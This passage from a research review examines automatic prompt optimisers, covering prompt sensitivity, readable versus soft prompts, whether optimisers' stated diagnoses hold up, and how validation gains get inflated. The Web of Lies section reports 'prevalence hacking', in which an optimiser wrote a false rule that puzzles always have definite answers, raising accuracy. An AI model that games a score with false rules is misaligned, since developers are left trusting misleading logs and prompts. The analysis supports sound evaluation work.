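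More recent tests suggest that average scores now depend less on wording, and that the scoring method caused part of the earlier variation. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) gave seven models the same questions in 12 paraphrased formats. When they scored Gemma-2 on science questions by the probabilities it gave to the answer options, its accuracy ranged from 25% to 90%, with a standard deviation of 0.28. When another model compared Gemma-2's written answers with the correct ones, the standard deviation fell to 0.005. The one-word rule in round 3 of the shop's log may also have raised the score because of how answers were scored.

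Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, tested models that reason at length before answering, using 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test. One prompt asked only for the answer, another described the model as an expert instructor and set out a method, and a third required a single letter. GPT-5 scored 98.8%, 98.6% and 98.6%, and Claude Opus 4's scores varied just as little. The scores were too high for any prompt to raise them much, but a bad prompt could have lowered them substantially, and none did. If an optimiser had produced the expert-instructor prompt, its advice would have been sensible but made no measurable difference to the score.

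Average accuracy can stay steady while individual answers change. In Hua and colleagues' study, human annotators checked a sample of the answers and found that the model was either right under all 12 formats or wrong under all 12 for only 73% of the questions. *What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (2026) tested models that answer questions about medical slides. Paraphrasing the questions had no detectable effect on accuracy, but it changed between 8% and 23% of the answers. Sadrieh's *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026), a study of four models, attributes 54% of the variability on individual examples to the interaction between phrasing and example. A wording that helps with one question may hurt with another, so one wording is rarely best for all of them.

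Evidence is mixed on whether better models will be less sensitive to a prompt's wording. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) found less sensitivity in larger models and in those trained to follow instructions. But *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026), which tested models that score recorded behaviour against an instruction, found that greater size alone didn't make the scores more robust to paraphrase. Reasoning before answering made GPT-5.1's scores more robust and Claude Sonnet 4.6's less robust.

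Some prompt optimisers use a language model to judge the executor's answers, and the wording of the judge's own prompt can affect its judgements. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) gave five models judging instructions in five wordings that people had rated as highly equivalent. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. Kappa was 0.89 across repeated runs with one wording, but averaged 0.40 across different wordings. Human raters given the same paraphrases reached 0.80. Wordings with more similar meanings, as measured by a standard language tool, did not produce more similar judgements. The validation scores in an optimiser's log may therefore depend on the phrasing of a judging prompt that the optimiser never edits.

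### Instructions for the wrong task

Researchers can also test whether a prompt's literal meaning matters by giving a model irrelevant or wrong instructions. Webson and Pavlick (2021), in *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?*, did this with the models of that time. The models had to answer yes or no to whether one sentence follows from another. Some prompts asked this properly, while others asked about something else or inserted an unrelated remark.

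T0++, a model trained extensively on instructions, reached 78% accuracy when prompted to say whether the second sentence was justified, and the same accuracy when prompted with "Is that grammatically correct?" All the sentences were grammatical, so answering the grammar question correctly would have scored only 52.7%. Models that first learned from a few examples did about as well with irrelevant prompts as with proper ones, even GPT-3 with its 175 billion parameters.

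The prompts did affect the models' performance. The models usually did much worse when given the two sentences with no other text, and at least one kind of misleading prompt hurt every model that learned from examples. Without examples, T0++ also did better on average with proper instructions than with any other kind. Webson and Pavlick suggest that the prompt and the examples may interact in complicated ways. Two sentences and a yes-or-no question may also have been enough to suggest a familiar task, whatever the question said.

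Current models respond strongly to at least some changes in what a prompt says. *Mind the GAP* (2026) tested six models that could use tools under three system prompts: one neutral, one stressing safety and one encouraging tool use. GPT-5.2's rate of safe tool use ranged from 16% to 73% across the prompts, and the other models' rates varied by 29 to 45 percentage points. The 2021 results therefore don't mean that today's models disregard instructions, though they still show why a good score can't prove that a model did what its prompt literally asked.

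### Whether readable prompts perform worse

If unreadable prompts can work so well, requiring readable ones might reduce performance. In *Towards Interpretable Soft Prompts*, Patel, Wang and colleagues (2025) set two conditions for an interpretable prompt and tried to optimise for them. The first is faithfulness, which they define more narrowly than Jacovi and Goldberg do. A soft prompt is faithful if the text made from its nearest tokens captures what the soft prompt does. They propose three measures of the gap between the soft prompt and that text: the distance between their vectors, the difference in the model's outputs and the difference in task performance.

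The second condition is scrutability, which means that a person can understand the text. Since people can't rate every candidate during a search, the researchers used perplexity as a proxy. Perplexity is low when a language model, here GPT2-XL, assigns high probability to each word given the words before it.

Their first experiment used the small model T5-small to answer yes-or-no questions about a passage. Soft prompts reached 62% accuracy, but their nearest tokens were a jumble, much of it Romanian. The method from *Hard Prompts Made Easy*, which keeps the prompt tied to real tokens, reached only 38%, the same as no prompt at all. The researchers therefore turned to RLPrompt, which uses reinforcement learning to train a network that writes prompts as text. They added a reward for low perplexity and asked a small version of GPT-2 to classify film reviews as positive or negative:

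| What the search rewarded | Accuracy | Sample five-token prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | 0.81 | Role Owner Media Widget profoundly |
| Accuracy and, with a small weight, low perplexity | 0.71 | Buffer Response Pattern Cache absolutely |
| Low perplexity only | 0.50 | Site Style Set Style : |

Even a small reward for low perplexity reduced accuracy, from 0.78 to 0.69 with 15 tokens, and the prompt still contained nothing about films or opinions. The sample prompt kept repeating "Site", "Manager" and "State". Repetition easily lowers perplexity, because a language model gives a word a higher probability once it has appeared several times. On a second task, rewriting reviews in another style, performance fell less and individual words became easier to recognise, but they still didn't form sensible phrases.

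Patel and colleagues observed the trade-off only in small models and with one proxy for scrutability, perplexity, which they acknowledge may be a poor measure. These results don't establish that the trade-off is fundamental, as they claim. Their two conditions also don't test whether a text optimiser's prompt works because of its meaning. Any prompt made of words is perfectly faithful in their sense, since it is its own text, so an ordinary English prompt from GEPA would meet both conditions even if its meaning had nothing to do with its effect.

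Nando Tezoh, Umar and colleagues (2026), in *BayesPrompt*, argue that optimisers produce gibberish because nothing in their objective favours normal language. Their method looks for a question q that would lead a model to a given answer a, and it favours questions with a low value of

−log P(a | q) − log P(q)

The first term is low when the question makes the answer probable, and the second is low when the question is natural language. The search begins with a question from a model trained to write backwards from answers. It then randomly inserts, deletes and replaces words, and usually keeps changes that lower the total.

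On 371 pairs of questions and answers with Llama-3.2-1B, the method produced far more natural questions than token search, and the model's confidence in the answer was only slightly lower than with the original question. A judging model picked the method's questions in 329 cases, but its instructions included naturalness as a criterion, and the competing methods had started from random tokens. Token search came much closer to the method when it had the same fluency term and starting questions.

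BayesPrompt shows that gibberish is avoidable with only a small loss of confidence. It does not show that the readable questions work because of their meaning, since P(q) favours normal language whether or not it relates to the answer. Some of the questions also miss the intended meaning. For the two sides in the First World War, the method produced "was the and fought in ww1 together too?", and the model answered "France". The method also recovers questions for single answers, whereas a prompt optimiser must find instructions that work on many inputs.

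Hu and colleagues offer better evidence against a fixed trade-off. They told Qwen2.5-7B to love a certain animal, had it continue sequences of numbers, and then tried to recover the instruction from the numbers alone. Their method, SALVE, trains a soft prompt on the data, asks the same model to put it into words, and builds up the text from the sentences that fit the data best. The recovered prompts named the right animal in 18 of 20 runs, and they were more fluent and fitted the data better than those from any other method. When the researchers used them as system prompts, the model chose the expected animal 88% of the time, so the words themselves had the effect they described.

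Fluency scores failed again in their results. Token search with a fluency penalty produced strings such as "mmC says", followed by fragments about leaves and photos. Yet its prompts had a better average fluency score than OPRO's plain English ones.

### Prompts written by language models

Most of these unreadable prompts came from methods that adjust tokens or vectors. GEPA, OPRO and ProTeGi use language models to write prompts, so the prompts in their logs are commonly readable without any special reward for readability. This readability comes from the way the optimiser writes, and its instructions would be just as clear if they were useless.

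In Hu and colleagues' experiment, OPRO, running on GPT-5.4-mini, produced clear prompts for the number data, including one that began "You are a strict numeric puzzle solver." None of its 20 prompts named the animal, and on average they fitted the data worse than an empty prompt. A reader could not tell from the wording that the prompts fitted poorly, because the data did consist of number puzzles.

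A sentence in a prompt can also work exactly as written and still mislead a reader about the task. *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization* (2025) analysed the parts of a successful, readable prompt for logic puzzles and found a strongly worded rule never to answer "unknown". The rule raised the score because the other answers are more common, even though "unknown" is sometimes correct.

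To find out whether the meaning of a sentence causes its effect, a developer can replace the sentence and keep the rest of the prompt fixed. For the shop's refund rule, the replacements might be:

| Replacement | Expected result if the meaning causes the gain |
|---|---|
| Use the refund category only when the sender wants a repayment. | Mostly the same emails improve |
| Choose refund only if the customer does not ask for money back. | Real refund requests lose the refund label |
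| Choose a seat only if the conductor asks for your ticket. | The gain disappears |

If the sentence about the conductor helps as much as the original rule, the gain doesn't depend on the rule's content about refunds. The second replacement, which negates the rule, is harder to interpret. Some models handle negation badly, so a failure to reverse the labels might only mean that the executor failed to process the word "not". The developer should also try several paraphrases and compare the labels email by email, since two wordings can have the same accuracy but get different emails wrong. Even if all the results are as expected, they show only that the meaning matters. Finding out how the network uses that meaning requires measurements inside the model.

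## Experiments on the optimiser's stated reasons

Many optimisers write a diagnosis of a prompt's faults before they change it. Rewording the finished prompt tests how the executor responds to it, but not whether the diagnosis was right. To test diagnoses, researchers have given optimisers false information about the executor's mistakes and measured whether the resulting prompts got worse. They have also given optimisers prompts or transcripts with a known fault and checked whether the optimisers found it. In several of these experiments, optimisers wrote sensible advice, and sometimes raised the score, without identifying the fault.

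### Wrong answer labels and the gradient analogy

ProTeGi and TextGrad use written criticism as a counterpart of the gradient, which shows how a small change in each weight would affect a network's error. In *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*, Melcer, Chen and colleagues turn this analogy into a testable claim, the gradient hypothesis, that a language model's feedback behaves like a gradient and that the chain rule of calculus applies to it.

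Let θ be the prompt, x a question, y the correct answer and ŷ the executor's answer. The loss L(x, y, ŷ) is a short text containing the question and both answers. In a chain of criticisms like TextGrad's, the criticism of the answer corresponds to ∂L/∂ŷ, and the criticism of the prompt corresponds to

∂L/∂θ = (∂ŷ/∂θ) (∂L/∂ŷ)

In numerical training, the counterpart of rewriting the prompt would be the update θ′ = θ − α ∂L/∂θ. Prompt rewriting has no equivalent of α, which sets the size of the change.

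If feedback works like a numerical gradient, correct answers should matter a great deal, because a gradient computed from wrong answers pushes a network towards those answers. Melcer and colleagues therefore compared runs with correct labels, deliberately wrong labels and no labels. They used expert-level science questions from GPQA Diamond, logic puzzles called Web of Lies, and Multistep Arithmetic, which uses made-up mathematical operators. The wrong label was the next option along for a multiple-choice science question, a random answer for a puzzle, and the true result plus a random integer between −10 and 10 for arithmetic. Each question kept the same wrong label throughout, which gave the optimiser something consistent to learn.

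Claude 3.7 Sonnet played every role. Each run lasted ten rounds, with three questions per round. In "naive" runs the new prompt always replaced the old one. In "validated" runs the optimiser wrote three candidates per round and switched to the best only if it beat the current prompt on 50 held-out questions. Validated runs use many more tokens, so each configuration had only 5 of them, compared with 30 naive runs.

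Wrong labels caused no statistically significant loss of accuracy on any of the three sets. Missing labels caused a significant loss only on Web of Lies, and only in naive runs. It seems odd that missing labels would do more harm than wrong ones. This may be because a random answer to a puzzle usually contains a definite yes or no, so it still shows the optimiser that answering "unknown" throughout was wrong.

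These null results are informative only if the experiment could have detected a loss. The researchers calculated its statistical power, the probability of finding an effect that really exists, for a large effect of 0.8 standard deviations. Power was 0.79 for each naive comparison and 0.12 for each validated one. With four comparisons per set of problems, the chance that at least one would detect such a loss was 0.96. The naive results are therefore good evidence that wrong labels don't generally cause a large loss. They are much weaker evidence against a smaller loss, because on the same assumptions a naive comparison would detect a loss of 0.5 standard deviations only about 36% of the time. A validated comparison would miss even a large loss about 88% of the time, which is a serious gap because GEPA and most other practical optimisers select prompts by validation score. The study also used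 only one model and one implementation.

Even with the wrong labels, the optimiser still saw the questions and the executor's full answers, so it could have noticed that an answer broke off at the length limit or skipped its reasoning. Much of the gain therefore seems not to depend on knowing which answers were right, but the experiment doesn't show that optimisers ignore what executors do. Melcer and colleagues suggest that optimisation mostly teaches the format of the task and general habits, such as reasoning before answering. In support of this, asking the model to improve the prompt without any examples raised accuracy on GPQA Diamond and Multistep Arithmetic. Feedback from examples worked better on Multistep Arithmetic and, in naive runs, on Web of Lies.

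Melcer and colleagues also tested for overfitting. When a network trains for a long time on a few examples, its accuracy on those examples keeps rising while its accuracy on new ones stalls or falls. They ran the optimiser for 100 rounds on 30 questions, five times for each set of problems. Accuracy on the training questions was about the same after ten passes through them as after one. When the labels were wrong, the prompts never led the executor to reproduce them. A long prompt has room for 30 answers, so the optimiser evidently wasn't including them.

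*STEVE* (2026) reports contrary results. One round of feedback on cases the executor had failed raised accuracy considerably, while feedback on cases it had got right lowered accuracy sharply. Many rounds on hard examples made the prompts worse, which the paper attributes to overfitting. The first result may be compatible with the other study's, because a model that has to criticise a correct answer must invent a fault, while an answer with a wrong label may still contain real faults. The studies disagree on overfitting, possibly because they used different models, tasks or training examples.

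### A false instruction that raised the score

Melcer and colleagues also traced the origin of the rule never to answer "unknown", which came from one of their most successful prompts for Web of Lies. In these puzzles, characters make claims about who is lying, and the executor must decide whether each of three named characters tells the truth. Occasionally there are too few clues to decide, and the correct answer for that character is "unknown".

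The prompt came from a run with a critic, a separate model call that scored each answer from 0 to 100 without access to the correct answer. The correct answers served only to improve the critic's own prompt. The instruction took shape in five steps:

1. The executor attempted a batch of three puzzles and answered "unknown" for every character.
2. In a puzzle about Raymond, Murphy and Sima, the critic asserted that all three tell the truth, and gave the executor's answer a score of 0. The executor's answer was wrong, but so was the critic's, because the clues leave one character's status open.
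3. The feedback on the answers observed that the executor gave up too easily, which was true. It added that the puzzles "are designed to have definitive answers", which was false.
4. The feedback on the prompt recommended stressing both points.
5. The new prompt warned against concluding "unknown" prematurely. Two rounds later it stated that the puzzles "ALWAYS" have definitive answers and that "unknown" is a sign to dig deeper.

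The researchers tested each section of the final prompt alone, then tested the prompt with each section left out. The section with this rule had a clear effect on accuracy. They call this kind of gain, which comes from avoiding a rare answer, "prevalence hacking".

A false rule can raise accuracy. Suppose an executor answers "unknown" for at least one character in 40 out of 100 puzzles and is right in 8 of them. A rule against "unknown" turns those 8 into errors. If the executor solves 20 of the other 32 when it has to give a definite answer, accuracy rises by 12 points, although it now fails every puzzle whose correct answer includes "unknown".

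In runs where the optimiser saw the correct answers, it usually wrote a gentler rule, such as to try several approaches before concluding "unknown". This advice was more accurate but less effective, because the executor often followed it only partly and gave up early.

Someone reading this log would have good reasons to accept it. The complaint fits the transcripts, since the executor did give up on all three puzzles. The critic's verdict names the characters from whom the deduction should start. Each piece of feedback follows from the one before, and the resulting advice is what a teacher might tell a pupil. The score then went up. Even the removal test supports the instruction, since the section did affect accuracy. To find the mistake, a reader would have to solve the puzzle, compare the critic's verdict with the correct answer, or split the validation score by correct answer, which would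 show accuracy collapsing on the "unknown" cases.

### A fault that GEPA never corrected

The false rule about "unknown" improved the prompt, but *Reflection in the Dark* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which the optimiser added reasonable advice, left the real fault in place and ended with a worse prompt.

The fault was in GEPA's official seed prompt for GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. The prompt requires structured output with two fields, "final_answer" followed by "solution_pad" for the working. A language model writes its output in order, so the executor had to give its answer before doing any working. Liu and colleagues used Qwen3-4B as the executor, with its separate reasoning mode switched off. It scored 23.81% with this seed and 85.59% when they swapped the two fields and changed nothing else.

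GEPA reduced the score to 13.50% with Qwen3-8B as its optimiser. With GPT-4o-mini, the final score was 23.43%, almost the same as the seed's. GEPA's log contains no stated reasons, so Liu and colleagues inferred the diagnoses from the edits and sorted the diagnoses into categories such as reasoning, task instructions and missing knowledge. In the four configurations they analysed, no edit addressed the order of the fields.

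The edits themselves look helpful. In the run the researchers print in full, GEPA added notes that a round trip is twice the one-way distance, that each successive discount applies to the already reduced price, and that the executor should check its sums. Each note addresses a mistake the executor could have made. The validation score in this run rose from 26% to 38%, so anyone relying on the log would have seen progress, although the validation set had only 50 questions.

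A second seed prompt asked only for a "final_answer" field and left the executor nowhere to write its working. Over 14 rounds, GEPA added an instruction to solve the problem step by step, but it also prohibited explanations in the output and never added a field for them. The score rose from 20.67% to 21.68%.

Liu and colleagues attribute these failures to the optimiser's expectations. A model shown wrong answers to arithmetic problems proposes causes it already rates as likely, such as careless calculation, and the layout of the output isn't among them. Changing the optimiser didn't help, so Liu and colleagues consider this a limit of the approach rather than of a weak model. But they tested only two small optimisers, which is too little evidence for that conclusion. A much stronger model might well detect that the answer comes before the working.

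### VISTA's labelled hypotheses

Liu and colleagues designed their own optimiser, VISTA, to make the diagnosis explicit. It keeps GEPA's pool of prompts but separates diagnosing from rewriting. One model call receives the current prompt, some failed examples and a list of common faults, and proposes three hypotheses. Each has a label from the list, a description of the fault and a suggested fix. Another model call then rewrites the prompt separately for each hypothesis. The executor tries all three rewrites on the same batch of eight questions, and VISTA calculates the gain from each:

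Δᵢ = acc(πᵢ, M) − acc(π, M)

Here π is the current prompt, πᵢ is the rewrite for hypothesis i, M is the batch, and acc is accuracy. VISTA selects the hypothesis with the largest gain, provided the gain is positive. It then runs that hypothesis's rewrite on the validation questions and logs the label and gain beside the new prompt. To widen the search, VISTA ignores the list for about one hypothesis in ten and begins about a fifth of its rounds from a blank prompt.

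VISTA reached 87.57% from the same faulty seed. For the first round, its log shows the label "cot_field_ordering" (chain of thought and field order) and a rise in validation accuracy from 30% to 78%. Liu and colleagues write that in such a log "each transition has a causal explanation and a verified performance delta". They are right about the verified delta, since VISTA measures the gain from each rewrite. Whether the label explains the gain depends on what else the rewrite changed.

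The third round comes closest to a proper test. VISTA returned to the seed and changed only the order of the two fields, and validation accuracy rose from 30% to 86%. This result and the one for the seed that the researchers repaired by hand leave little doubt that field order was the main fault. The evidence comes from the edit, though, and would be just as strong without a label. In the first round, the rewrite with the same label also recast the whole prompt in a structured format and added a worked example, but VISTA logged the entire 48-point gain as due to field order.

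With the seed that had only one field, VISTA applied the label "cot_field_ordering" in each of the first two rounds, although there was no order to correct. The first rewrite under that label got two fewer questions right than the seed, out of eight. The second got six more right, because it added a field for the working. A reader who relied on the label would think that the working was in the wrong place, when it was missing.

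The selection rule is partly responsible for such mismatches. It picks the rewrite that scores best, and that rewrite's label becomes the official cause. Liu and colleagues write that the selected cause is whatever "empirically produces the largest improvement". But a rewrite can improve the score even if its label misidentifies the cause. In one later round, the rewrite with the largest gain on the eight questions had the lowest validation score of the three.

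VISTA's success also depends heavily on its list of faults. Liu and colleagues wrote the list by hand, with six named faults and a category for anything else. The first entry describes an output format that "requires the final answer before the reasoning steps", which is exactly the fault in the seed. Their tests of different versions show how much the list contributes:

| Version | Accuracy from the faulty seed (%) |
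|---|---|
| GEPA | 13.50 |
| GEPA with restarts from a blank prompt | 15.69 |
| The same, with three rewrites tested in parallel | 20.17 |
| The same, with hypotheses from the list | 79.98 |
| Full VISTA | 87.57 |
| VISTA without restarts | 86.81 |
| VISTA without restarts or the list | 22.97 |

Adding the list of six faults raised accuracy by 59.81 points, and removing it brought accuracy back to about the level of the seed. Without the list, asking the model for three explicit hypotheses and testing each did not find the fault. No version of the experiment removes only the entry on field order. If accuracy fell to about 20% in that test, the researchers who wrote the entry would deserve the credit for the diagnosis. If accuracy stayed high, a list of other faults would have been enough to make the model look more widely. Another good test would be a seed with a fault that is not on the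 list.

The paper's mathematical argument has the same limitation. If each round finds the true cause with a fixed probability β, the search takes 1/β rounds on average, so a higher β makes it faster. Liu and colleagues argue that the list raises β, but only for causes on it, and they acknowledge its limited coverage. When they started from the repaired seed, VISTA scored 87.34% and GEPA 86.53%. All these figures come from runs with a single random seed.

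It is still sensible to give an optimiser a checklist of known faults. VISTA's labels are best read as a record of which fault each rewrite was meant to address, together with the measured result. GEPA's log does not record the intended fault.

### Made-up errors and planted faults

Ma, Wang and colleagues had noticed the influence of an optimiser's expectations two years earlier, in *Are Large Language Models Good Prompt Optimizers?* (2024). They used GPT-4 as the optimiser and Llama-2-70B-chat as an executor. In one experiment they altered the executor's answers and showed GPT-4 a sample of them as if they were real mistakes. On three of four tasks, the prompts improved about as much as with real mistakes. On the fourth, counting objects, they did slightly worse.

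The feedback on the counting task suggests why. GPT-4 often warned that the executor might not count "a" or "an" as one. This warning made up 12% of the feedback on the made-up errors, 20% on Llama-2's real errors and 22.7% on GPT-3.5-Turbo's. GPT-4 sometimes repeated it even when the prompt already contained clear guidance on this. From the second round on, more than half of the feedback on a prompt repeated something from that prompt's history. Ma and colleagues conclude that the optimiser may be making educated guesses from its knowledge of the task. Such guesses can be correct, but readers can't learn much about the errors from a diagnosis that stays the same when the errors change.

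Optimisers have improved since then, and their edits can follow their diagnoses closely. In *Reflective Prompt Tuning through Language Model Function-Calling*, Fatahi Bayat, Aminnaseri and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 revise prompts using reports on every failure in the training set. A separate model call wrote up to three diagnoses of each failure, and software grouped similar ones together. For each type of failure, they calculated how often each type of edit followed. On questions that require combining several documents, failures to connect the documents led more often to edits about relations between facts. But on a set of specialised numerical problems, many different failures led to much the same edits.

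Fatahi Bayat and colleagues describe the result as "interpretable prompt optimization", though they call these links associations, not causal effects. The links suggest that the diagnoses influenced the edits, at least on some tasks. They don't show that the diagnoses were true, because an edit can fit a diagnosis that is wrong.

To test whether a stated reason is true, researchers need failures whose cause they already know. In *VERSE*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) created such failures by inserting a faulty step into transcripts of a software agent's work. A language model that read the transcripts picked out the faulty step, or one next to it, 57.3% of the time. This is far better than chance, since the median failed transcript had 129 steps. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) found lower accuracy with older models and systems of several agents. In its main comparison,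 the best method found the exact step in at most about a quarter of the failures.

Wang and colleagues also compared optimisers' predictions with the results. With each edit to an agent's prompts, tools or workflow, the optimiser named the failed tasks it expected the edit to fix. Across 18 runs, only one in ten of those tasks passed in the next round. A correct diagnosis followed by a poor repair would also count as a failure, so the figure doesn't measure the share of true diagnoses, but it does show that a confident prediction in a log is weak evidence until someone tests it.

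*VERSE* includes a proof that reading alone has a limit when the evidence is ambiguous. Suppose that a failure has two possible causes, which need different repairs, and that the first has probability λ before anyone looks at the evidence. Let β₀ measure how far the evidence overlaps under the two causes. It is 1 if the evidence is equally likely under both and 0 if it settles the matter. However carefully an optimiser rereads the evidence, its probability of choosing the wrong repair is at least

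λ(1 − λ)β₀²

The shop's wrong refund labels have two possible causes, mentions of money and the order of the categories. Suppose the two are equally likely beforehand, and the wrong answers show a certain pattern with probability 0.8 under the first cause and 0.2 under the second. The overlap is √(0.8 × 0.2) + √(0.2 × 0.8) = 0.8, so the error is at least 0.25 × 0.64 = 0.16. The actual error of the best possible guess is 20%. A better-written diagnosis would not lower it, but a new experiment could. The optimiser could move "refund" to the end of the list and run the same emails again. If that test pointed to the right cause 90% of the time, following it would halve the error to 10%.

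The proof assumes that the evidence is an accurate sample of what happened. But optimisers such as GEPA use the executor's chain of thought as evidence, and this may not faithfully describe how the executor reached its answer.

*ImproveAnyTask* (2026) applies the same principle to an agent that retrains models, changing their weights. In one run, the agent noticed that 4% of the outputs broke off early and trained the model to write shorter answers. Accuracy fell because the diagnosis was wrong. The paper's remedy is to remove the suspected cause before any training, for instance by raising the length limit, and then rerun the failed examples. If they succeed, that supports the diagnosis but, as the paper notes, doesn't prove there are no other causes.

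### Useful prompts from wrong reasons

A defender of these methods can reply that a prompt optimiser is meant to produce good prompts, and that a wrong reason may do this as well as a right one. *Feedback Descent* (2025) accepts that written feedback is "not a literal gradient" and may occasionally contradict itself, but argues that feedback only has to suggest a direction that is likely to help. If a critic says that the horn in a drawing needs a clearer shape, a small change to the horn will probably improve the picture. The method's steady gains across several tasks support this argument.

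Ma and colleagues doubted GPT-4's diagnoses, but they too found evidence that its reflections add useful content to prompts. They took prompts that had been through one or two rounds of reflection and searched for better wordings with the same meaning. On most tasks, this gave higher scores than the same search from the original prompts, even though much of the feedback was repetitive and may not have described the real errors. General knowledge of a task, such as the advice to count "a" as one when counting objects, can improve a prompt whether or not it explains the latest mistakes.

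A correct diagnosis can also lead to an edit that fails. When Ma and colleagues had GPT-4 insert simple, checkable instructions into the prompts, such as including the word "Alright" in the response, Llama-2-70B-chat followed them less than half the time in most rounds. GPT-3.5-Turbo followed them less than 30% of the time. Current models follow instructions much better, but a rejected edit is still poor evidence that the reason given for it was wrong.

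The defence works best where general advice is enough to raise the score. It fails for GEPA's field-order problem, where many rounds of good advice about arithmetic could not fix a fault that only a correct diagnosis or a lucky edit would have removed. It also ignores changes in the task. The rule against "unknown" is useful as long as that answer is rare. If a new batch contains many puzzles with no definite solution, a developer who knows why the rule works can delete it, but one who believes the log will keep it, because the rule appears there as a fact about how the puzzles are made.

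## Repeated runs and the effects of single edits

The validation score may rise only because of which examples happen to be in the validation set, in which case there is no real improvement for a stated reason to explain. Even when the improvement is real, the logged edit may combine several changes, only one of which mattered.

### Why the best of many prompts looks better than it is

Suppose an optimiser writes 20 equally good prompts, each with a true accuracy of 60%, and tests each one on its own 50 randomly chosen examples. The standard deviation of a single score is

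√(0.6 × 0.4 / 50) ≈ 0.069

or about 7 points. The highest of 20 independent draws from a normal distribution lies, on average, 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. The winning prompt will therefore score about 73% and appear 13 points better than it is.

Most optimisers test every prompt on the same validation set, which reduces this figure. An easy set raises all the scores together, including the seed's, and gives no prompt an advantage. Let ρ be the correlation between two prompts' results on the same example. The winner's expected advantage is then

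1.87 × √(1 − ρ) × 0.069

If the prompts in every pair are both right or both wrong on 88% of the examples, ρ is 0.75 and the advantage falls by half, to about 6.5 points. That is still as large as many published gains.

The shape of the score curve can also mislead. *SPLICE* (Acharya, Studans and colleagues, 2026) describes an optimiser that edits a prompt section by section, stores each candidate's first validation score and always keeps the best candidate so far. The paper proves that the best score can never fall under these rules, whatever the optimiser proposes. Random edits could therefore produce the same steadily rising best score if a few happened to score well. The paper also notes that the winner's validation score is biased upwards, because it is the maximum over the whole search. Its final results come from a separate test set that the search never uses.

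One alternative is to score every candidate again on n fresh examples in each round. If the search keeps W prompts and writes k new ones from each, the probability that the best prompt's true accuracy drops by more than ε in a round is at most

W(1 + k) exp(−nε²)

With W = 4 and k = 3, keeping this probability below 5% requires 145 examples for a drop of 20 points and about 2,300 for a drop of 5 points. This is a worst-case bound, so smaller sets will often be enough, but it does not guarantee a probability below 5% for either drop with a validation set of 50.

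Scores can also change while the prompt stays the same. In *Compile as Hypothesis*, Yang and Li (2026) tested the same prompt on graduate-level science questions twice within 48 hours, and it scored 0.87 and then 0.65. They attribute the drop to a temporary change in the provider's service, since the earlier behaviour soon returned. They also found a commercial gateway silently sending some requests to a different model. An optimiser running at the time would have recorded the change in score as an effect of whichever edit it was testing.

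### Gains measured against chance

Marchenko and Somov (2026), in *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific*, calculated how large a gain luck alone would produce. They collected prompts from GEPA, ProTeGi and several other optimisers, with Gemma 3 12B as the executor, and added eleven one-line variants of the seed prompt that differed only in how strictly the executor should treat doubtful cases. The tasks divide into groups, such as comments that mention a particular religion or sentences from a particular genre. They scored each prompt by its lowest accuracy on any group.

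For the chance baseline, they drew 4,000 random samples from the test examples and rescored every prompt on each one. They then subtracted each prompt's observed gain from its gain in each sample, so that on average no prompt was better than the seed, and recorded the best remaining gain in each sample. Because all the prompts were scored on the same samples, the method accounts for the correlation between them.

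| Task | Prompts | Best gain | Average best gain by chance | Probability of so large a gain by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments in English (CivilComments) | 36 | 0.019 | 0.027 | 0.74 |
| Contradictions between sentences (MultiNLI) | 33 | 0.038 | 0.014 | 0.014 |
| Toxic comments in six languages | 20 | 0.034 | 0.019 | 0.13 |

On CivilComments, the best of 36 prompts gained less than the best of 36 useless prompts would gain on average. In 31 cases the prompts significantly changed the executor's accuracy on whichever class, toxic or harmless, it handled worse, but no prompt significantly improved accuracy when both classes counted equally. A log of these runs would contain sensible advice about toxicity and a higher final score, without any real improvement in accuracy.

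The same measure can understate a real gain. One GEPA prompt raised accuracy on Amharic, the seed's worst language, by a significant 6.1 points. German then became the worst language, so the official gain was only 2.4 points.

Marchenko and Somov found four prompts that significantly improved results on the group that did worst under the seed prompt, and ran them unchanged on GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3-235B. None of the gains survived, and two of the prompts made results significantly worse on at least one of the new models. Selecting a lucky prompt can explain why a gain disappears on a second test, but not why it becomes a significant loss, so these prompts were probably fitted to Gemma's particular errors. In experiments by Agrawal and colleagues, GEPA's prompts transferred much better from Qwen3 8B to GPT-4.1 Mini. The difference may be due to the tasks, since classifying borderline comments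 involves few facts to learn and many thresholds to adjust.

Yang and Li found no significant gains on qwen3.8-flash, a model that reasons before it answers. They tried four optimisers: a search over prompts built from fixed components, a version of that search guided by a profile of the model, GEPA, and ESPO, which chooses among rewrites by repeated resampling. On 190 science questions, five of the arms they compared scored between 0.853 and 0.868, and GEPA ran for 28 rounds without accepting a new prompt. The model already answered all 60 problems in a competition mathematics set correctly, so no prompt could have raised its score there.

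This evidence is weaker than it sounds. By default, Yang and Li used 20 test examples and a very small search budget, so their experiment would miss many moderate gains. There was also an exception on a financial task, where GEPA raised the score of another model, gpt-6, from 0.70 to 0.84, although the component search had found nothing. Using a strong reasoning model therefore doesn't rule out gains from optimisation.

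The repeated runs are more informative about stability. One version of the search began by applying preset rules based on the model's profile. On the financial task, two of its five runs ended at about 0.57 and the other three at about 0.13, while the unoptimised prompt scored 0.67. A developer who ran this optimiser only once could have got either result.

### Tasks that give the optimiser too little signal

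Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *p1* why the same optimiser may succeed on one task and make no progress on another. They used reinforcement learning to train a small model, Qwen3-4B, to write system prompts for a frozen copy of itself. This worked on IFBench, which tests whether a model follows exact instructions about the form of an answer, but not on the AIME mathematics problems. The pattern was the same with GEPA, which raised the IFBench score from 35.0% to 39.1% but left the AIME 2025 score almost unchanged, at 46.9% compared with 47.0% before.

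Take a single question, N prompts and M responses under each prompt. If prompt n has probability pₙ of producing a correct response, its measured score has a variance of pₙ(1 − pₙ)/M from luck alone. The expected variance of the scores across all the prompts is

((N − 1)/N²) Σ pₙ(1 − pₙ)/M + (1/N) Σ (pₙ − p̄)²

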